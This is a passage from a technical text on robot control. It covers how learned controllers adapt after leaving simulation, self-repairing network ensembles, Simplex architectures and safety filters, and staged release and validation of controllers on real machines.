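Controllers can also adapt after they leave the simulator, and the mildest form of adaptation keeps their weights fixed. In rapid motor adaptation, the method behind the third row of the biped table, a network summarizes recent sensor readings in a few numbers that indicate the current conditions, and the controller takes these as an extra input. The network learns in simulation, so the method still depends on the range of conditions simulated.

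Further training on the robot can go beyond that range, but it risks the downward spiral described with the theory of transfer, in which a critic trained in simulation steers the controller towards commands whose return it overestimates. In tests with a simulated race car, As and colleagues demonstrated this after a mild change in the car's dynamics. As the car's performance fell, the critic overestimated the return in more and more situations. An engineer who monitored the estimated return instead of the actual one would have thought the car was performing better than it was.

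To find out what prevents the spiral, researchers carried out more than 100 training runs on three real machines: an arm that lifts a cube, a four-legged robot that follows joystick commands and a race car that parks. Before further training, the arm reached the cube but often failed to grasp it, and the car tended to overshoot.

Keeping old data helped. At first, half the examples in each update came from earlier data and half from new runs, and the share of new data then rose to 100 percent. Simulator data are slightly wrong for the real machine, but they stop the critic from changing abruptly. If no old data were available, the robot could run the unchanged controller for 5 to 20 attempts before it started learning. The walking robot and the car needed this, but the arm learned well without it.

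The controller also had to change more slowly than the critic. The researchers updated the critic 20 times for each update of the controller and made the controller's updates smaller. When they updated both equally often, none of the three machines improved, even with data collected beforehand.

With these measures, the arm succeeded almost every time after about ten minutes of training. The evidence is unusually good for work on real robots, because the researchers tested the measures separately and repeated each experiment three times. The main drawback is the human labour, since somebody has to reset the robot after each attempt and monitor its safety. The robot also needs a reward it can compute outside the simulator, and any flaw in that reward affects how a real machine behaves.

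### Networks that repair one another

*Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling a robot with several networks together, each of which receives only a random selection of the sensor readings. If a sensor breaks, the networks that never used it still work. The method needs no reward or human help.

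Every network outputs a command μ and a variance σ², which is large when the network is uncertain. The program combines them one after another:

k = σ̄² / (σ̄² + σₙ²), new μ̄ = μ̄ + k(μₙ − μ̄)

The bar marks the combined result so far. If one network outputs a command of 0.2 with a variance of 0.01, and a second, affected by a broken sensor, outputs 1.0 with a variance of 0.09, then k is 0.1 and the combined command is 0.28, close to the first network's output. After each step, training moves all the networks towards the combined command, and it moves the uncertain ones most strongly.

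In simulation, the researchers added an offset to one joint reading of a four-legged robot, which then couldn't walk. With learning switched on, ensembles whose networks each received 50 or 70 percent of the readings recovered to nearly their original performance within 100 episodes. Ensembles whose networks each received all the readings did not recover, and neither did any ensemble with learning switched off. When a joint reading failed and stayed at zero, the ensemble recovered only partly. Learning also let a simulated runner travel further before it collapsed under slowly increasing sensor noise.

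The controller updates at every step, but recovery took many episodes. A real robot that cannot walk in the meantime might need someone to pick it up. Lemmel and colleagues have not yet tested the method on hardware or with different sensor faults at the same time.

This method is vulnerable because it trains the networks to match the ensemble's own output. If the confidence levels in the example were reversed, with a variance of 0.09 for the healthy network and 0.01 for the one in error, the combined command would be 0.92, and training would pull the healthy network towards the error. The networks would also agree more, so a monitor that measures disagreement would raise fewer alarms as the controller got worse.

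### Whether adaptation hides a fault

Even a correct adaptation can hide damage. A hard impact that offsets a joint reading may also crack the joint. If the robot adapts to the offset and soon walks normally again, its operators have less reason to inspect it. Integral control hid the weakening actuator in the same way.

A robot that has recovered from one sensor fault may also be much more vulnerable to the next, because it has fewer usable networks left. Suppose an ensemble has five networks, each of which uses any given sensor with a probability of one half. The chance that all five depend on one particular sensor is 3 percent, but the chance that all five depend on at least one of two particular sensors is 24 percent.

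Repair can also cause a distribution shift. If a controller has learned to drive a race car on a worn tyre, fitting a new tyre changes the conditions again, and the learned behaviour no longer suits them.

Controllers should still be allowed to adapt. A robot far from any workshop may have to keep working with a broken sensor, and stopping can be more dangerous than continuing. But engineers should keep a record of the adaptation. They can keep a frozen copy of the original controller, feed it the same sensor readings and log how far its commands differ from those of the adapted one. A steadily growing difference is a reason to inspect the robot even if the task is going well, although engineers can't tell from it whether the cause is a fault or a heavier load. The frozen copy is also useful after a repair, when the original controller may fit the machine again.

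### Simplex and safety filters

Engineers can also assume that the learned controller will sometimes fail, and limit the consequences. In the Simplex architecture, a decision module chooses between the learned controller, which normally runs the machine, and a simpler fallback controller. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a decision module that checks both the machine's state and the main controller's proposed command.

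Let R be the set of states from which the fallback controller provably keeps the machine safe. The switching condition is:

keep the learned command only if every state the machine could reach before the next check lies in R

Otherwise the fallback controller takes over. It must do so while the machine is still inside R, because nobody has proved that it can help outside R. The field of real-time reachability studies how to calculate the reachable states fast enough. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) names it as a basis for switching.

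The unstable machine makes this concrete if its command u cannot go beyond −1 or 1. At a positive deviation x, full correction gives dx/dt = x − b, so the machine can recover only if x is less than b. For b = 1, R contains all deviations smaller than 1 in either direction. If the module checks every 0.1 seconds, its model predicts

next x = (x + u) · e^0.1 − u

At x = 0.9, a command of 0 leads to 0.995, and the module accepts it. A command of 0.5 leads to 1.047, so the fallback controller takes over.

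A safety filter uses the same prediction but changes the command only as much as necessary. Here it would reduce the command from 0.5 to 0.05. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts this gradual intervention with Simplex's hard switch.

### A proof about the wrong machine

The proof behind R holds for the model, which may be wrong under the new conditions. If the actuator has weakened to b = 0.7, the machine can recover only from deviations below 0.7, but the module still uses a limit of 1. From x = 0.75, the deviation grows even under full correction and takes 1.8 seconds to reach 1. During that time, the module treats recovery as certain and gives no warning.

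The module could detect the error by comparing its predictions with what the machine does. From x = 0.75 with full correction, it predicts 0.724 at the next check, but the machine reaches 0.755. This comparison takes little computation, and repeated differences in the same direction would be a good reason to stop trusting R. The comparison doesn't help if the sensor that measures x is wrong.

Designers can also prove safety for a range of machines. To cover actuators with b as low as 0.6, they would have to shrink R to deviations below 0.6. The learned controller would then have a 40 percent smaller operating range on a healthy machine, and the proof would still not cover a machine with b = 0.5.

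Several designs relax the demands on the fallback controller. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) check that it is safe while the machine runs instead of proving this in advance. In designs of this kind, the machine can always return to the last path that passed the check, so a neural network can serve as the fallback controller. The team proved that such networks prevent collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the networks occasionally issue unsafe commands.

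In the traditional design, the fallback controller keeps control once it takes over, which is safe but wasteful if the danger is brief. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) added a way to return control to the learned controller and used the dangerous situations to retrain it. Their case studies include an artificial pancreas and a ground rover moving among obstacles.

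These proofs apply only if the models of the aircraft, the rover or the patient are right, and they do not establish how often that is the case. A trial on real machines would have to measure how many takeovers occurred, how many were necessary and how many came too late. The best-known system used in flight guards against the errors of a human pilot rather than those of a learned controller. Some American F-16s have carried it since 2014. It takes over shortly before the aircraft would hit the ground, and the US Air Force credits it with saving several pilots. This is good evidence that automatic takeover can work in service, but not that it would cope with the errors of a neural network.

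A fallback controller can also hide a decline in the learned controller. If the fallback catches every mistake, no accident occurs and the machine only becomes a little slower. Engineers should therefore count takeovers even when they all succeed. They should also include the protective system in training. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that safety mechanisms such as virtual walls often exist only on the real robot, where they change its behaviour and widen the reality gap.

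### Releasing a controller in stages

Because each of these methods can fail without an obvious sign, it makes sense to hand over control to a new controller gradually. In shadow running, the new controller receives live sensor readings while the old one still runs the machine, and a program records the commands the new controller would have given. This is safe and can reveal gross errors, such as a reversed sensor. But it tests the new controller only in situations that the old one steers into. Like the error rate on the expert's own states in imitation learning, the recorded difference between the two controllers' commands reveals little about how the new controller would recover from its own mistakes.

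In the next stage, the learned controller operates the system, but only within a limited range. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend starting at low speed and without abrupt manoeuvres, because model errors, delays and sensor noise then matter less. As and colleagues similarly restricted their walking robot to a narrow range of speeds in simulation, and further training on the real robot then made it more robust to new commands. Waymo narrowed the range of a system already in service when it restricted freeway driving after its cars had entered construction zones.

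Success at one stage is limited evidence that a controller will succeed at the next. Slow movement is a poor test of fast movement for the same reasons that it is safer, much as Ariane 4's flights were a poor test of its software at Ariane 5's speeds. Each stage therefore needs its own trials, and detecting rare failures takes many runs. A controller that fails in 1 percent of runs has about a 5 percent chance of completing 299 in a row without a failure. To rule out a failure rate of 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence, engineers need about 3,000 runs without a failure.

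Recording how far the machine gets provides more information than counting successes. The bicycle team used 79 runs on four days to estimate the distance travelled before a fall, separately for two parts of the trail. They used the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which can also include runs that ended without a fall.

After a change, the earlier trials no longer fully apply. As part of the procedure for transfer, Aljalbout and colleagues recommend that engineers repeatedly evaluate the controller on the real system, adjust the simulator to the results and train again. The retrained controller is a new one and has to pass the trials again, preferably including some that did not guide the adjustment. Engineers also have to repeat the trials after fitting a new gripper, remounting a camera or updating a motor program, even if nobody has changed the controller.

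Engineers would constantly have to revalidate a controller that learns at every step. They can instead let it learn for a while, freeze it and test the frozen version before it takes over. If it has to keep learning in use, they can validate the limits placed on it, for example a Simplex module whose proof doesn't depend on what the controller has learned. They must still recheck that proof whenever the machine changes.
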